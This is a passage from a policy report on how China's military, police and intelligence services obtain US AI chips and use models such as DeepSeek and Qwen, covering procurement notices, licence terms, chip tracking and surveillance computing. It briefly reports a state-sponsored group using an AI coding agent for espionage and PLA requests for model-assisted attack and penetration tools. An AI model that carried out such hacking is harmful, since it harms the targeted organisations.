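| Surveillance and base security | Over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones in a single request; recognition of people wearing masks |
| Communications and cyber | Detection and jamming of satellite signals; tools to trace intruders; tests of encryption methods |

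Probasco and her co-authors did not count the notices by use, because many were vague or covered several tasks. They did see a persistent interest in tracking ships and submarines, which would help the PLA against the US Navy in a war over Taiwan.

Most of the PLA's requests involved small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. It may also be trying to attract commercial suppliers, which would explain why it describes sensitive projects so openly. But many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

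CSET's earlier study of contract awards suggests that the budgets are small. The 2,090 awards with a published value averaged about $256,000, roughly the price of eight H200s at $30,000 each. That is too little to train a frontier model, so a project of this size has to adapt one that somebody else has trained. The PLA therefore gains from the large sums that civilian developers spend.

However, only part of the PLA's wish list depends on those developers. Better language models matter more for planning, translation, propaganda and cyber operations than for spotting ships in satellite pictures. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser export controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and use all these systems. Their evidence shows that the PLA wants them but doesn't measure how much American chips would help with each.

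The notices also stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. The study therefore mostly describes demand before Chinese open-weight models became widely known.

### Requests for DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

CSET's later research covers that period. In an April 2026 article for the Emerging Technology Observatory, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick describe requests for language models in four kinds of work:

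- For data analysis, a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a system using a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- For drone command, another buyer wanted a DeepSeek-enabled system to control groups of unmanned vehicles.
- For cyber work, a unit in Anhui province asked in March 2025 for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence. It wanted the range to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
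- For psychological operations, a buyer sought a DeepSeek model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

The joint House report of November 2026 lists more requests, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). As early as October 2024, a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system on which developers would work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A project announced in May required DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models to run on an internal military network without internet access. In July, a buyer wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions, a use that CSET's definition would have excluded.

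The House report also cites a 10 July notice for a military cyber range. That notice uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration that McFaul and Bresnick quote from the Anhui notice. The PLA may have reissued an old request, or a second unit may have copied the wording. Anyone adding up notices from different studies could easily count one project twice.

Military buyers clearly favoured DeepSeek at first. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to an October 2025 article that the Taipei Times reprinted. Jamestown found dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek over six months. But these were a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement website, which posts around 25,000 a day. The requests from 2026 suggest that military buyers now consider models from several developers, though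 there are too few requests to establish a trend.

Reuters also looked at papers and patents. In February 2025, Norinco, the land-weapons conglomerate, unveiled the P60, a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms that target other drones and light aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built.

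Some claims about performance are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The planners would then be spending about 17 seconds on each scenario, which suggests that nobody timed people doing the task. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) warns that Chinese developers and sellers of such tools probably have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

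Not everyone in the PLA accepts the claims. According to Jamestown, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought V3, which Jamestown calls "more compact", suited these vehicles better but sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the two models are the same size. The experts or Jamestown may have been thinking of smaller models that DeepSeek released under the R1 name.

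Everyday use is better documented in the arms industry. A senior figure at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that the institute's engineers were using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aeronautical research. A design office can benefit from a model long before the PLA trusts one in combat.

### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

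The November 2026 House report also presents evidence of contact between Zhipu, a leading developer, and the PLA, in an annex of no more than about a page. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that the investigation behind the report was mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models.

According to IANS, the two House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understood that the bureau's work included signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. In US intelligence reports, that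 phrase normally means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgment.

A cyber unit that only wanted to use GLM-5.2 could download it, so repeated visits are some reason to suspect that the bureau wanted more, such as help adapting the model or early access to the next one. But officers might also visit to warn a company about foreign spies. The House report's classified annex may contain stronger evidence.

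Even if the channel exists, it shows little about the effect of chip exports. McFaul and Bresnick note that Zhipu reportedly trains language models on Huawei's chips, though it may also have rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. A military benefit would be easier to trace to American chips in DeepSeek's case, because DeepSeek has published much more about the hardware it used.

### One case from chip to request

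In May 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s. It wanted to use them with DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for research on "electromagnetic-characterization" and "infrared-characterization" modelling. These terms probably refer to predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

DeepSeek-70B is most likely one of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. To make it, DeepSeek took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the American company Meta and trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The table shows the steps in this case, from the chips to the laboratory.

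| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia made for China | DeepSeek's technical papers | Documented by the developer |
| R1 helped produce the training examples for the 70-billion-parameter model | DeepSeek's paper on R1 | Documented by the developer |
| The laboratory wanted that particular model | Matching name and size | Inferred |
| The laboratory asked for H100s to use with it | McFaul and Bresnick's account of the notice | Documented by CSET |
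| The laboratory received the chips and used the model | None | Unknown |

Chips sold to China therefore very probably contributed to a model that a military laboratory wanted. But Meta had already trained Llama on its own Nvidia chips outside China and published the weights. Meta's terms forbid military use but don't stop anyone from downloading the model. Without any chip exports to China, the laboratory could still have had a 70-billion-parameter model, but without the improvement in reasoning that R1 made possible.

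The number of chips also hints at the laboratory's plans. At two bytes per parameter, the two models take up about 204 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of three 80-gigabyte H100s. Training all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The laboratory may have wanted to train DeepSeek-70B further on its own data, though it could also have wanted the extra chips to run more queries at once.

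### What procurement notices leave out

Probasco and colleagues say that the procurement notices they studied do not show whether a request led to a working system that the PLA adopted. Reuters likewise could not determine whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout for threats and clear explosives. A unit may cancel a project, reject what the supplier delivers, or leave the software unused.

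The published notices leave out classified purchases. The award notices that McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. The published notices may also be unrepresentative, because the PLA uses them partly to find suppliers it doesn't already know. Work that it gives directly to CETC or to its own laboratories is less likely to appear in them.

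An officer who downloads Qwen for free and installs it on an existing server buys nothing, so procurement records mainly cover projects that need new hardware or outside engineers. The records can therefore understate how widely the PLA uses civilian models. They can also overstate how many formal projects succeed. Many notices list only a developer, such as DeepSeek, and not the version the buyer wants, so a supplier could meet the request with a model that was already a year old.

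The PLA can keep such older models whatever Washington decides about chips, so export policy can affect only later ones. The effect depends on how quickly units adopt new releases. The Anhui unit asked for a DeepSeek-compatible cyber range about two months after R1 came out. If its supplier met a typical deadline of three to six months, the unit had its system five to eight months after the model's release. If China's next leading model were delayed, a buyer this fast could have to wait about that much longer to use it. The laboratory that wanted DeepSeek-70B might lose nothing from such a delay if a model of that size was good enough for its research.

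## How the armed forces obtain US chips, and whether licence terms can stop them

The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s is one of many Chinese military buyers that have named American chips in public notices. These notices are a way to test Jensen Huang's claim that the PLA could not rely on US hardware.

### What military buyers have asked for

The broadest public study of these purchases comes from WireScreen, an American company that compiles data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a specific AI chip.

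| Nvidia chip | Records | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | For about a year, until October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Never |
| H800 | 17 | Until October 2023 |

The counts include chips that were on open sale in China. Some of the A100 records may date from before the ban, and WireScreen places the A800 records in the year when that chip was legal. Buyers on the Entity List could not lawfully have obtained either chip, even when they were legal for others. The 58 H100 records are stronger evidence, because Washington restricted that chip before Nvidia began shipping it.

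The Cyberspace Force was the largest buyer among the PLA's branches, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The records also include the Rocket Force, Aerospace Force, Air Force and Joint Logistics Support Force, as well as units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. Some requests are easy to miss, such as one The Wire China reported from late 2022, when a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing ordered four Nvidia workstations as part of a construction contract.

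In the largest contract, worth 396 million yuan ($55 million), the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 servers from the distributor Digital China. The price works out to about $116,000 per server, so each might hold eight A100s, or about 3,800 chips in all. But WireScreen's announcement does not name the chips, and Digital China also sells servers built on Huawei's processors.

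Writing for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, McFaul and Bresnick also count hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most were for chips that the buyer would install itself. In July 2025, for example, a buyer wanted a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which might mean modelling weapons. Other units wanted to rent computing power; in a July 2024 notice, one sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100s or A100s.

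Huang's claim is therefore wrong about the PLA's laboratories and cyber units. It may be right about weapons and command networks, where losing a supplier would do more harm. McFaul and Bresnick found that many notices require domestic technology, but could not assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. WireScreen found that units often tried to put Nvidia chips into servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase looked domestic.

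### From an award to a delivery

WireScreen writes that the PLA has been "acquiring" these chips, but its sister publication, The Wire China, notes that the records do not show whether controlled items reached the military. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, nevertheless told The New York Times that the records showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military.

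The records alone don't support wording as strong as Costello's, but it is unlikely that none of the chips arrived. Military buyers kept making awards for years, which would be strange if suppliers had always failed to deliver. There is also some evidence from outside the records. Sitonholy, then an elite partner of Nvidia, won a 780,000-yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The US Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation, though nobody has shown that it fulfilled that contract.

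The controls did disrupt military purchasing. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, failed to complete some purchases after the 2022 and 2023 restrictions and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by lowering its technical requirements and using new suppliers.

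The total is probably small by commercial AI standards. If the average record covered eight chips, or one server, the 540 records would come to about 4,300 chips over seven years. That is about a twentieth of the number of H200s Nvidia has sold to China under licence.

### Universities with military ties

Universities publish more detail about their purchases than military units do. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS considers this an underestimate because it counted only chips named in the purchase documents.

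However, a tie to the defence industry is weak evidence of military use. The examples in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* include four A100s that a state telecoms institute bought to manage communications. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a research institute owned by the shipbuilder CSSC, issued a tender for two A800s to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract.

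The best-documented case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The university, one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known Chinese supplier, according to a Reuters investigation (Baptista, 2026, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

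The two chips went to the management school, which makes a military purpose less likely. The university's five contracts for rented computing are better evidence. In January its cybersecurity school rented two servers, each with eight H200s, for seven months to do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In April another of its institutes rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, work that is useful for aircraft and missiles but also for bridges and wind turbines.

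The January rentals cannot have used licensed H200s, because the first ones reached China in August. The October purchase could have included them, but the records contain little about where the chips came from. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before signing, so this award is somewhat better evidence of delivery than an ordinary request.

The university paid about $61,500 for each H200, roughly twice the usual $30,000, though the price may have included other parts. Renting was much cheaper. If the chips ran around the clock, the January contracts cost about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip-hour. At that rate, the university could have rented two chips for more than four and a half years with the money it spent on its two H200s.

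Other buyers in Baptista's review of 26 records include Beihang University, which bought four A800s in April, and Shenzhen University, which bought three H100s in September. Baptista had reported in March that Beihang had also bought a workstation with four A100s and that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought a server with eight A100s. The Harbin notice dates from July 2025, so C4ADS may have counted the same chips. The PLA's Air Force Medical University also issued a tender for eight H200s, according to Reuters.

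### What small clusters can do

Nvidia responded to the WireScreen study by saying that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and that the military's requests were for far fewer. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The company is right about frontier models, but "a few dozen" is too low for what the PLA has requested. The request for sixteen H100s and a January 2024 request for four A100 servers could alone account for 48 chips, if each server had eight. Most military work also needs far fewer than 100,000 chips. The table shows what clusters of different sizes can do in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed.

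| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 2.5 × 10²² | Running a 70-billion-parameter model for an office and adapting it to the office's documents |
| 100 H200s | 3.1 × 10²³ | Serving Kimi K3 to a large organisation, or training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch |
| 3,800 A100s | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | A training run slightly larger than DeepSeek V3's |
| 100,000 H200s | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | A training run between those of Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 |

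A small cluster can easily adapt an existing model. Eight H200s can train a 70-billion-parameter model further on 100 million tokens of military documents in under four hours, as this takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take them more than 60 years.

Password cracking needs even less. The unit that wanted the four A100 servers required them to run hashcat, a widely used program that guesses passwords until one matches a stolen, scrambled copy. If 32 chips each tested 100 billion guesses a second against an old and weak scrambling method, they would try every possible eight-character password in about 35 minutes, but every ten-character one would take about seven months. Gaming cards do this work about as well, so controls on AI chips can do little to prevent it.

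Small clusters are also enough for many engineering simulations. The 24 A100s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented can do about 230 trillion operations a second at the 64-bit precision engineers often use, which is roughly what the world's fastest supercomputer could do in 2005.

The defence university's cluster is the only purchase in these studies that approaches the scale needed to train a leading model. If it did contain 3,800 A100s, the university could in principle have trained a model as large as DeepSeek V3, which was close to the frontier at the end of 2024. That is modest by 2026 standards, as Kimi K3's pre-training may have taken five times as much computing power as DeepSeek V3's.

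Nvidia also argues that Chinese-made chips could meet every military need "with millions to spare". Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its main AI chips by March 2026, so "millions" is only a slight exaggeration, and a few thousand would meet the PLA's known requests. But military buyers pay more and risk failed tenders to get Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Chinese chips don't serve them equally well. One likely reason is that much research code runs on Nvidia's CUDA software, and a laboratory with eight chips may not have the engineers to rewrite it. Without American chips, such a laboratory would have to spend more time and money, but it could probably still do the work.

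### What an H200 licence requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote several conditions into its January 2026 rule to keep licensed chips from the military. An exporter has to certify or document the following:

- Barred users: The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody on the Entity List takes part in the sale.
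- Remote access: None of these barred users will be able to use the chips over a network.
- Customer checks: The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter describes them to BIS. The exporter also lists the intended remote users who are in China or belong to Chinese companies.
- Models: If the buyer rents out computing power, it will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users whom the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees. It will not let barred users run such models remotely either.
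- Physical security: The exporter describes how the buyer protects the site.

The American laboratory that tests a sample of each shipment confirms only the chips' performance, not who uses them in China.

The condition on models is the most ambitious of the five because it covers what people make with the chips as well as the chips themselves. It applies only to developers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do. Read literally, it would stop Alibaba from publishing the weights of a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone, including the PLA, could download them. But Alibaba could still train its open models on other chips and use the H200s to serve customers. BIS would also struggle to prove a violation, because nobody can tell from a file of weights which chips produced it.

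### Resale, shared data centres and rented computing

A buyer needs another US licence to resell an H200 inside China, and BIS would normally refuse it. This rule is hard to enforce. Chips can change hands after import, front companies can hide the real user, and military-civil fusion makes commercial work hard to separate from military work, as Tang and Tran point out. US officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation.

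Screening customers by name works poorly in this market. WireScreen identified 374 suppliers, from publicly listed companies to one-person firms that did nothing but bid for contracts from a single blacklisted buyer. New companies have no record to check, and established ones are not always safer. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply the PLA or bodies on the Entity List. Nvidia replied that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives its products.

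Licence terms are more likely to restrain the largest buyers, which have much more to lose than a small reseller with no licence. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, and the company could lose its future supply if investigators caught it selling a few servers to a missile laboratory.

A military unit could rent chips in a shared data centre through a contractor or a university, without the chips ever leaving the licensed buyer. The operator can reject a customer that identifies itself as a PLA unit, but a software company with a military contract looks like any other software company. BIS receives a list of remote users, but the list shows whom the buyer intends to serve when the exporter applies, and a cloud company's customers change every day.

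The January terms apply only to chips exported under the new policy, so they do not cover renting older chips inside China. Chinese data centres already hold A100s and H800s from before each ban, along with smuggled chips. When the military rents chips, it sends its work to a domestic data centre over a network, so American officials have no shipment to stop. The Joint Logistics Support Force has awarded a 20-million-yuan agreement for GPU time to Paratera, a commercial computing company. One supplier charged 10 yuan per chip-hour for H800s in 2026, according to Baptista. At that price, the agreement would pay for about 230 chips running for a year.

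The November 2026 rule on remote access does not solve this problem, because the Bureau of Industry and Security aimed it at large data centres in third countries. Tang and Tran warn that customers can stay under size limits by splitting their work among several rentals, so a limit might have to be ten times lower to catch them. Even that would not help with the requests in these records, because any limit low enough to flag a rental of eight chips would also catch ordinary start-ups and university laboratories.

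### Location checks and other remedies

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, one of the measures attached to the annual defence bill. The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a technical mechanism that helps reveal whether exported chips have been diverted. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

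In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed ways to track chips and favoured two methods, physical inspections and ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. They found the ping method more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections.

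The method works because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or further north in China. A slow reply is less informative, since a poor connection can also cause delay. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it.

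Nvidia has privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, that such safeguards are feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia has software that can show which country some chips are in, but Tang and Tran write that it appears to cover only the Blackwell generation, so it would not help with H200s.

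One weakness of the method is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, which worked in up to 100% of cases in small tests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that even imperfect software would deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips. Faking the locations would be much easier for a buyer who wants only eight chips.

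Inspectors can count chips directly, but they can also be fooled. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, reports that federal prosecutors allege a customer in Southeast Asia showed auditors non-working servers in August 2025 after sending the real ones to China, and later used the same dummies to fool Commerce Department inspectors. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would accept "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends saving physical visits for high-risk exports because the visits are expensive, and notes that video inspections are cheaper but easier to stage.

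CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS also require companies to report each change of ownership. The table compares what these remedies could detect.

| Remedy | Chip smuggled from a third country to China | Licensed chip resold inside China | Licensed chip rented to a military user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location check | Usually, if the chip has the software | Only if it moves a long way | No |
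| Unannounced inspection | Yes, as a missing chip | Yes, if Beijing allows the visit | Only if inspectors see honest customer records |
| Ownership reports | The last declared owner | Only if the seller reports the sale | No |
| Customer checks | Only known front companies | Only known front companies | Only if the user gives its real name |

None of the four would find chips already in China when the requirement began. Location checks are precise to a few hundred miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not a Tencent data centre from a military laboratory in the same city. To be even that precise inside China, they would need trusted servers there. They would mainly help BIS, which has few investigators, decide which of many thousands of exported chips to look for.

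Better enforcement would hurt commercial smuggling more than military purchasing. The Wire China cites a CNAS estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. If Washington had stopped 90% of them, the remaining 14,000 would still have been more than three times the roughly 4,300 that the military appears, from its records, to have sought over seven years.

The US government can still make military buyers pay more and wait longer for chips. Licensed sales could reduce those prices and delays, because any H200 that legally enters China might be resold or rented out. If the price that universities such as Northwestern Polytechnical pay for H200s fell sharply, without a similar fall elsewhere, that would be an early sign that licensed chips were being diverted.

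## Use by the police and intelligence services

Chinese police search huge stores of video, phone records and case files, mostly about people inside China. A simple model that runs on every camera can be more useful to them than a much more capable one that they only have the computing power to run occasionally. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) also spies abroad, where its hackers compete with defenders who may have better models. A shortage of chips would therefore mainly limit how much the police can watch, but it could also limit how good the ministry's tools are.

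### What the police use AI for

A vision model extracts data from a camera picture, such as a face, a number plate or the size of a crowd. Other software then matches the data with phone, travel and address records. A language model can make these records easier to use. An officer can ask in ordinary words where a car was last week, and the model writes the database search, summarises the results and drafts the report. It can also read posts or transcribed calls and flag those officials want to see.

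Much of this worked before today's language models existed. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), cites a police newspaper's 2020 account of how a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In 2023 a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered a platform that would analyse 2,300 video sources, spot illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. Baidu won the contract to build it.

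Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek's R1, and many police bureaus soon made similar announcements. One county bureau in Gansu said its system could analyse suspects' movements and help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and judge that the use of generative AI in these systems is still at an early stage.

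The Jamestown Foundation likewise found that most police applications of DeepSeek were pilots, and that bureaus used it mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. It cites a 2024 book for the second point, but the book came out before R1, so that claim is weaker than it looks. The AI Justice Atlas, an Oxford University overview, describes a police team that uses hundreds of AI models for fraud detection, crime prevention and investigations. Most of these models are probably small and specialised, given how many there are.

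Internet companies do much of the monitoring of online speech, because the law makes them responsible for what users post. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that the companies still need people for political and cultural judgement. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are too weak in Uyghur and Tibetan for effective monitoring, so the state is paying for specialised models. More text and recordings in those languages would improve this monitoring more than additional chips would.

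### Why surveillance needs inference more than training

Once a developer has trained a model, every police bureau can copy it, but the computing power needed to run it grows with each camera and phone call it monitors. Training a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch takes 100 H200s about three months. Using it to monitor one large district could take far more chips.

Pudong's command system was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. A small detector that only finds people and vehicles might need 10 billion operations per picture. A 7-billion-parameter model that can describe what the people are doing might process each picture as 1,000 tokens, which takes 14 trillion operations. The table uses these illustrative figures, along with the assumptions that each camera supplies one picture every second and that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

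| Task | H200s needed |
|---|---|
| Run the small detector on every picture | 7 |
| Run the larger model on every picture | about 10,000 |
| Run the larger model on one picture in 1,000, chosen by the detector | 10 |
| Transcribe a million hours of phone calls a day with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 16 |

Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate that the national Skynet project has 600 million cameras. Running the larger model on every picture from these cameras would take about 21 million H200s, roughly six or seven times the computing power of China's Huawei, smuggled and rented chips combined. If the detector sent only one picture in 1,000 to the larger model, the two models together would need about 36,000 H200s.

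The police can do a lot with few chips if they use a simple detector to filter the data well. With more chips, they could filter less and catch things the detector misses. But those chips need not be American. This work is inference, for which Chinese officials already tell companies to use domestic chips, and some police systems need no AI chips at all.

*Hardwired Repression*, a study for C4ADS (Kondi, 2026), describes a vocational school in Xinjiang that belongs to a paramilitary organisation under US sanctions. In October 2024 the school ordered a surveillance system for 796,900 yuan ($113,000). Fifteen face-recognition terminals, each with room for 50,000 faces, control access to the canteen and the buildings. The system sends an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The specifications call for ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards, which need no export licence.

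Kondi warns against drawing general trends from this case, but it shows how little computing power it takes to monitor a small population closely. Kondi also cites a Bloomberg analysis of plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. That would be enough for surveillance on a very large scale, but the figure counts planned chips, and companies elsewhere in China could rent them for ordinary commercial work.

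American companies helped to build the older systems. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that over 25 years they had sold billions of dollars of technology to China's police, government and surveillance companies. The technology included tools for "predictive policing", which analyse data to stop crimes or protests before they happen. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) argues for stricter US export controls to counter predictive surveillance. It draws on leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet firewall. Stricter limits on AI chips might make it more expensive to run large models on everything the police collect, but they would not affect a system like the school's.

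### How police contracts and AI companies strengthen each other

The best measurements of what police AI achieves come from economists' studies of face recognition in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020; about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019; and the software registered by 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies. It identifies 28,023 contracts between these companies and public security bodies, which include some city-management offices as well as the police.

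Local authorities bought more face recognition and more cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), face recognition purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. When protests break out somewhere in China, rain, thunder and other weather conditions in other places affect whether people there protest too. The economists tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police already had more face recognition.

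A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by about half when the police had also bought more cameras. AI bought by other government offices made no clear difference, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run cities. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size in the basic version.

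The suppliers benefited too. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Much of this software was for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts came from other government offices in similar places.

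Access to police video seems to help Chinese companies develop commercial products. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared police contracts in places with many police cameras and in places with few. Over three years, companies that won contracts where there were many cameras released about two more commercial products than those that won contracts where there were few. They could train their software on more faces and reuse what they had learned.

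This cycle depends on public money and police data, and US chip controls restrict neither. But both studies cover a period before modern language models, and they count products without measuring their quality. They can't show whether police work helps iFlytek as much, which Ryan and colleagues call a major supplier of language-model systems for the police, courts and prisons. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

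*China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) expects AI to reduce the party's reliance on human officers, but expects people to remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei 2026), a RAND report, raises the possibility that AI-enabled policing will create new vulnerabilities as it removes old ones. One danger is theft, since a system that brings everyone's records together is an attractive target. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people.

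### What is known about the Ministry of State Security

There is very little public evidence of how the MSS uses AI in its own offices. Citing internal memos, The New York Times reported in December 2023 that MSS officers had asked contractors for a program to track foreign diplomats and spies in Beijing's embassy district. The officers wanted it to combine data from cameras, number plates and phones into instant files on each person. The police do the same kind of data matching. The memos show only that the officers requested the program.

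Chip purchases provide no further information about the Ministry of State Security (MSS). C4ADS says the universities in its study used their academic status to obscure ties to intelligence and military bodies, but none of its published examples involves the MSS.

The minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI as a threat. In September 2026, he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. His comments are good evidence that the ministry's leaders follow American models closely, and it would be surprising if they had no interest in similar tools of their own.

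### Hacking with American models

More is known about hackers who work for the Chinese state, because some of them have used American models and the developers noticed. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic had detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. This attribution does not establish that the MSS was responsible.

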